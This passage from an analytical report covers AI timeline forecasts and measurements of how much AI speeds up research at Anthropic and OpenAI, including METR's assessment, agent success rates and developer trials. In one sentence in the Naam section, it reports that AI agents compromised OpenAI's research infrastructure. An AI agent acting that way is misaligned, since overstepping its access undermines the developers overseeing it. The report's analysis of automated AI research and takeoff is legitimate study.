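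There is a case for lowering the threshold much further. Cotra argues that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failed test, but a project that takes one person a year nearly always divides into pieces that take weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a large team of them might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. Still, lowering the threshold from Lifland's original ten years to 80 hours would remove eight doublings, or 32 months at four months each.

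By August the group itself saw the threshold as a serious weakness. In their next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes the companies' software engineers. They preferred uplift. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they extrapolated the amount above 1, so going from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling. The new method hardly changed the forecast dates. Uplift is much closer to the milestone than a test score is, but it is hard to measure, and the engineers' own estimates of it may be far off.

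### The update of 10 November 2026

The next revision changed the forecasts a great deal. METR had just estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, which by the same calculation means a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times from AI alone.

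The update focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches this milestone when a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters used several methods to estimate its date.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
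| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point adds a growing factor of uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software progress compounds without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

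The research-taste date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. For uplift per ECI point, the forecasters got a date of December from the staff's own reports, and a date of July by assuming that AI had given no meaningful help until 12 months earlier.

For the filtered model, the forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with its existing range of settings and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those reach the superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. This date is earlier than the one from research taste because most of the remaining simulations start with better AI judgement, and because they include the further speed-up that automation would bring. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than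 in most simulations that reach 1.7.

Taking everything into account, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. This forecast is more relevant to economic returns, but it covers when AI could do the work, not when it would be adopted.

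### Why the methods agree

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. All of them take their definition of the milestone from the same team, and most use data from the same company. The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the forecasters used the filtered model to decide which AI Futures Model settings were plausible. Both uplift methods draw on what Anthropic's staff say about their own speed. The filtered model directly uses METR's estimate of the recent pace, and the forecasters call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

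Davidson's toy model is weak evidence for an early date. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress compounds even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the evidence on that condition "could still go either way", and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

The filtered model relies on a small fraction of its simulations. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in use, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, so the filter discards nearly all the simulations. This is the right procedure if the model's structure is correct and only its settings were off. But if the structure is wrong, the remaining simulations reach 1.7 for the wrong reasons, and there is no particular reason to trust their forecasts beyond that point. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source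 of the error and could not reach a strong conclusion.

The figure of 1.7 is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, one model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. That would leave a factor of 1.6 to explain, only slightly below the forecasters' estimate. But Tadepalli expects that experimental compute mattered about as much as AI did, so that each accounts for a factor of about 1.4.

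Tadepalli also finds the staff's reports hard to believe, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic ought to prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. This objection weakens the two uplift methods more than the research-taste date, which comes from the measured pace of progress.

Even people who share the group's concern have not fully endorsed its dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and suspects that many people who changed their minds in November were responding to evidence they should have used months earlier.

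### Scoring the earlier forecasts

Forecasters have for years used trends in computing power to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra built an influential model of this kind in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over six years, those rates compound to gains of about fivefold and more than 700-fold. Cotra had warned that the estimate for algorithms was based on very little research.

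In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. That looked far too low once Opus 4.6 appeared, because the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. Extending the horizon of about a work week reported in November at METR's latest doubling time gives roughly 50 hours at the end of the year. This is twice the January forecast and half the March one, and not far above the 40 hours Cotra originally gave as the 80th percentile. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast was less wrong than it seemed in March.

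AI 2027 erred in the opposite direction, at least at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That figure is an average covering benchmark scores, data centre construction and effects on research. The group put AI's help to research, the effect that matters most for a takeoff, at only 17% of what it had predicted. By November, it judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change is real progress, but such a large swing in nine months also shows that people have trouble measuring the effect.

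Todd (2026) makes the widest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events), AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
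| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
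| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd expected faster progress than most, but still greatly underestimated it on both benchmarks. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, but only slightly. The developments they predicted in six months mostly took six to 18.

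The low forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons are closer to one mistake than to three, because they share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, so the forecasts came out too low. His median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may instead prove too high.

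Many forecasters seem not to have adjusted much. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The best models had already reached three hours in April, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach eight hours in early 2027. Anyone who forecasts 2030 must either expect a sharp slowdown or not have extrapolated the trend.

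Few forecasters gave probabilities for an acceleration itself. In a pilot survey with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely one was. It defined an acceleration as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which would be a tripling of the pace. The experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups nearly agreed, with the experts at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%. Success on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would not have changed their forecasts much, because many already expected it.

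Nobody can score these answers yet, because the last period that counts is 2027 and 2028. If progress ran at twice the old pace in the first of those years, it would need to run at four times the old pace in the second to qualify. But a doubling of the pace at one leading company, two years before the deadline, makes 8% look low.

The AI Futures Model did worse on the closest thing it has had to a test. It gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its authors now accept. Even good forecasters sometimes see 4% events happen, and the speed-up is itself an estimate with wide error bars. If the true figure is 1.2, at the low end of the range, the result is less surprising. Still, the forecast was directly about AI's effect on AI research, and even the group's most aggressive member was too cautious.

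### An event with no past cases

Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities are weak evidence that a forecaster is right about takeoff, because people with different views on takeoff mostly predicted similar benchmark results. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did only slightly better than people who expected it sooner, by a margin that could easily be chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what would follow from high benchmark scores, so both could forecast the scores correctly for years without settling it.

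The pilot survey found the same split over the effects of AI progress. Experts gave each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance of more than 18%, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but a gap remained. Experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas. Superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder extreme events even if it had. Accurate capability forecasts, even over a decade, would therefore not settle which group was right.

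A forecaster also can't correct for past underestimates by moving every date earlier, because those underestimates concern how fast scores rise. A takeoff also requires AI to get from superhuman AI research to superhuman work of every kind, a step that no one has a track record of forecasting. The AI Futures Model treats this step as a further stage of the same research. Tadepalli objects that progress might stall there for lack of data from outside AI research, and that METR's findings at Anthropic have no bearing on whether it will.

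The record does provide some evidence about economic returns, because part of the outcome is already visible. Revenue has beaten most forecasts, including the one in AI 2027, which weakens the sceptical view that AI companies would struggle to find customers. Forecasters were right that GDP and employment would show no large effect by now, so their record gives no reason to expect effects on the wider economy sooner than they forecast.

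The forecasts in the November update can be tested soon. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028, every method in the update will have failed. Because the methods share many inputs, this would amount to a single failure of those inputs, and it would not settle whether progress can compound at a slower pace. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though the forecasters are urging companies and governments to slow it. If they succeed, 2027 could pass without a takeoff, and that would not show whether the forecast was right.

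## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

The forecasts that moved to 2027 in November depend heavily on one measurement, which METR made inside Anthropic. OpenAI has also published data on how its researchers use AI, and Google has published a little. These measurements are the most direct evidence available on whether AI speeds up AI research. But each company decided what outsiders could see, and the measurements cover different things.

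### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

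The published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

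METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the trend includes models that have not been released to the public. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single large jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The later internal models scored too high for that explanation.

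*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. Forecasters extend only the slope, because the jump happens once. If the right ratio is 1.63, every wait they calculate from 1.9 should be about 17% longer.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among a benchmark's questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the problem of scale again, made worse because Anthropic's models now answer most of the questions correctly.

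When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the measured acceleration was not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

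METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The judgement is based partly on evidence that METR could not publish, and most but not all of the team agreed with it.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs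 of life".

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test Anthropic's public models, compare their scores with Epoch AI's index and fit different trend lines to METR's chart. These checks provide evidence of some acceleration, but don't establish how large it is.

Outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores, which are needed to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. METR neither requested nor received access to these models, so it worked from Anthropic's records instead of testing them. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the 80% figure and on its finding that no significant bottleneck was expected in the next 12 months. Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

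Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued, plausibly, that the details could help rivals speed up their research. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make METR's judgement more credible, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

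Brinsa recounts an earlier case in which Anthropic left important details out of a public report. The August risk report said there was a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in a private version, which METR read, was just below 2. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than any reasonable margin of error, so "about 2" would have been a fairer description than "not yet 2".

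The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company crosses it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In filings for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

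### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra reaches the figure of about ten, the labour uplift needed to double the overall pace, in three steps.

Algorithms come first. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute, c, and algorithmic efficiency, a. If overall growth doubles while c stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor k:

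c + k · a = 2 · (c + a)

k = 2 + c / a

If training compute grows half as fast as algorithms improve, k is 2.5, and if the two grow equally fast, k is 3. Cotra first estimates a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that doubling the rate of gain on the AECI means doubling the growth rate of effective compute.

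Next comes the need to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its past trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The labour needed is the square of the speedup only because labour and compute are assumed to be equally important, and nobody has measured their relative importance well.

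The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first would no longer double it some months later. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, and calls the result very uncertain.

The second step gives quite different results under other assumptions. The table shows the labour uplift before any allowance for harder ideas.

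| What changes | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Cotra's assumptions) | 4 to 9 times |
| Labour has a weight of two-thirds, experiments one-third | 2.8 to 5.2 times |
| Labour has a weight of one-third, experiments two-thirds | 8 to 27 times |
| Experimental compute is 1.5 times its old trend | 2.7 to 6 times |
| AI has made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 to 3.2 times |

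The last row matters most because an AI contribution of 1.4 is well within METR's uncertainty. If the true contribution is that small, an uplift of about three is enough, and the case that something extraordinary is happening inside Anthropic is much weaker.

The allowance for ideas getting harder to find, on the other hand, may be too small. Suppose, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, that algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and that research effort had to triple each year to sustain that pace. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms would be about 1.5 times as efficient as on the old trend. Sustaining the new pace would then take 1.5 times as much research effort, and 2.3 times as much labour. Cotra's range of four to nine would become roughly nine to 20, and would keep rising for as long as the fast pace lasted. If the true uplift is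 only ten, either the acceleration is very recent, ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the calibration assumes, or something besides labour helped.

An uplift of ten in this sense is a very strong claim, because it means that AI helps as much as if everyone could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. Giving each researcher ten assistants would usually help less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for a fourfold uplift of this kind, which is whether a company would be equally happy to have no AI but get four hours of work from each employee for every hour that passed. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had produced even a fourfold uplift.

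Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had already objected that an earlier Anthropic survey had a small sample and a problematic framing (METR, 2026). The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore adds little evidence. An estimate based on output is lower but also rough. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers an uplift of more than two from this, if the code is as good as it used to be. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

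### Which links in the feedback loop look stronger

Even a large uplift today doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each.

Davidson now sees a much stronger link between AI capability and research labour, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour while scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. On METR's chart, scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If the uplift to research labour went from almost none to tenfold over those 29 points, each point added roughly 8%. That is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues derived from an earlier staff survey, though they considered it inflated. METR's evidence makes the 9% figure look more believable, because Cotra's estimate of the uplift comes from measured progress rather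 than staff's reports about themselves.

Research also depends on experiments, so 8% more labour adds less than 8% to total research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, each point added only about 4%, well below the roughly 15% that the same calibration requires for self-sustaining acceleration. The latest points may have added far more than the average, but the public data can't show whether they did.

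The evidence only slightly changes Davidson's view of how labour affects total research effort. A doubled pace of research counts against the strictest bottleneck views, but it is too slow to test a milder view that Davidson finds more plausible, in which limited computing power stops the acceleration at several times today's pace. The evidence also can't show whether the best new algorithms need ever larger training runs, because Anthropic's training runs were still growing.

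The link between research effort and better AI looks a little stronger. Part of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI, which may mean that progress had become easier to make. If sceptics are right that AI did little to speed up Anthropic's research, then a given amount of research must have produced more progress than anyone expected, which also makes an explosion more likely once AI can do the research. Davidson notes that this doesn't follow if hiring or experimental compute also grew unusually fast. Both are plausible, since METR did not rule out unusual growth in compute and one of Anthropic's own researchers attributed the acceleration to hiring.

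### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more detail about daily work than Anthropic, but less about the overall pace of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how quickly its research staff adopted coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. The median researcher used them modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. The agents' total running time was shorter than the researchers' working time until June, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person worked.

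Researchers also began using agents for different tasks. In January they mostly used them to write code. By August they had increased their use for every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share understates planning's importance a little, because planning takes fewer words than code, but OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

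The number of experiments per researcher was also higher than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns that its computing power grew a lot in the same period, so the extra experiments can't all be credited to AI. It expects overall progress to speed up by less than the increase in these counts, because the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' time.

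OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives more recent figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day and that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000. OpenAI's success rates are more informative than spending, which measures how much AI the company uses rather than how much it benefits. The rates cover real tasks that researchers gave to agents, sorted by how long a person would probably have needed, and count a success only if the agent had no help. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two success rates.

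| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's original seven-month trend but slower than its recent 3.6-month trend. The horizon itself is far shorter than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. The 80% estimate is fragile, since the horizon would have appeared to shrink if the March figure for the shorter tasks had been 25% instead of 23%.

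The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves someone tedious work, but it doesn't replace the engineer who has to make the next model run efficiently.

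An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left sessions with unclear outcomes out of its September figures. If those sessions were mostly failures, the real success rates are lower than reported. This bias would create a false trend only if it changed over time, which is possible as tasks become more ambitious and harder to judge.

OpenAI also tracks the ECI of its own models, which is the nearest equivalent to METR's measurement at Anthropic. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's best models have gained about 19 points a year since August 2025, or 1.4 times the average pace of leading models since September 2024. That average includes the months since August 2025, so the acceleration relative to the pace before then is probably somewhat larger. OpenAI's acceleration still appears smaller than the 1.9 at Anthropic, and the 1.4 is close to METR's figure for all developers.

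### Naam's comparison

Naam reports ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google between internal and benchmark-based 80% time horizons. The internal horizons come from OpenAI's success rates and from similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark-based horizons are estimates, based on METR's tasks, for models with the same ECI scores.

The internal horizons are very short in absolute terms, at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. These figures follow from Naam's reconstruction of a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The ratio of 133 is less fair than the ratio of 33, because it compares the best models available with the ones people were using. That difference alone accounts for a factor of four.

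Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. The rough estimates in the table also show little growth in the 80% horizon, but they show fast growth in the 50% horizon over a similar period. Naam's result therefore shows slow progress in reliability more than slow progress in general. After agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July and August, which may have slowed improvement in those months. As agents improve, researchers probably also give them tasks that are harder but would take a person just as long, which hides some of the progress.

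Naam's essay considers three objections. The first is that it relies on the ECI, which Naam has to convert into time horizons. At about five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, a 33-fold gap equals 25 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the conversion is unlikely to be wrong by that much. But METR's horizons have errors too, including a possible error of a factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated. METR also timed newcomers, who in one comparison were five to 18 times slower than the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates of human time describe its own experienced staff, this difference could explain most of the gap.

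Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The public scores make this hard to believe, because OpenAI's best model roughly ties Anthropic's on the ECI. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but they would have to score about 25 points higher to account for a 33-fold gap. Anthropic's staff may still get more out of similar models, for example by using better tools or choosing tasks more carefully.

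The strongest objection is that some tasks inside a company may be impossible. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher may ask for something that can't work, leave out a file the agent needs, or change plans halfway. Suppose 15% of the company's tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's curve, this makes the measured 80% horizon about five times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to this problem, so it would have been a better basis for the comparison.

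Impossible tasks and the difference between newcomers and experienced staff could together account for a gap of 25 to 90 times, so Naam's ratios are compatible with METR's measurements being accurate for METR's tasks. Forecasters still can't rely on METR's horizons to predict what AI will do inside a company, because an AI doing real research must cope with unclear requests, missing files and experienced colleagues. Naam's comparison shows that the level of the benchmark curve is a poor guide to unaided work, but it gives much weaker grounds for rejecting the curve's slope.

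### Whether the companies' data conflict

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, whereas OpenAI measured how often agents finish a task without help. Both findings can be right, because a company's models can improve twice as fast as before even if its agents still fail at half of their three-hour tasks, as long as the agents help people enough in other ways.

The two are harder to reconcile if AI has made researchers ten times faster. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the task takes 117 minutes on average, so the researcher is only 1.5 times faster. At the 79% success rate on monitoring tasks, the researcher is about three times faster, and at the 25% rate on serving code, barely faster. Even an agent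 that never failed would make the researcher only nine times faster, because delegating and checking would still take 20 minutes.

If the researcher can instead rescue a failed attempt in another 20 minutes, their average time per task falls to 31 minutes and the gain rises to almost sixfold, with the unaided success rate still at 46%. Such rescues seem to be common. According to OpenAI's September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. Unaided success rates can therefore greatly understate how useful agents are to researchers who steer them. These rates are a better guide to how close AI is to doing the research alone, which a takeoff eventually requires.

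A tenfold uplift would also need AI to speed up nearly everything researchers do. If a tenth of their time goes to work that AI doesn't help with, the uplift can't exceed ten even if the rest takes no time. OpenAI's researchers still do most of the planning themselves, which makes a tenfold uplift there doubtful. Anthropic's staff may delegate more, or Cotra's estimate may be too high because AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR believes. Outsiders would need to know how much time OpenAI's researchers spend on interventions, and how often Anthropic's agents succeed without intervention, to decide between these explanations.

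## Experiments and output counts in software and research

An AI company can record how much its researchers use AI, but not how much they would have got done without it. A randomised trial decides by chance which tasks people may use AI for, so a clear difference in average time can be attributed to the AI. Researchers outside the companies have run such trials, counted finished work, and given AI agents whole research projects. The gains they found are mostly smaller when the thing measured is closer to a finished product, with some large exceptions in fields where results are easy to check.

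### METR's trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

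Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects and was unreliable, so the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about AI and may have kept using it when it was slowing them down. Screen recordings show that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

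This result is now historical, since it reflects the tools of early 2025. Even then, the researchers thought AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between how developers believed AI affected their speed and the measured effect is still relevant, because they were otherwise decent judges of their own work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

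The trial also shows that output counts can be misleading. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when AI was allowed, so counting lines would have made AI look like a large productivity gain even though the tasks took longer.

In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the real time savings.

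Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the experiment. Some refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

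A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by 90%. The whole list then takes 22% less time. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

Task times had also become harder to measure, because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models seem to speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it for an experiment.

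### What self-reports are worth

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI helped them. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was three times as fast.

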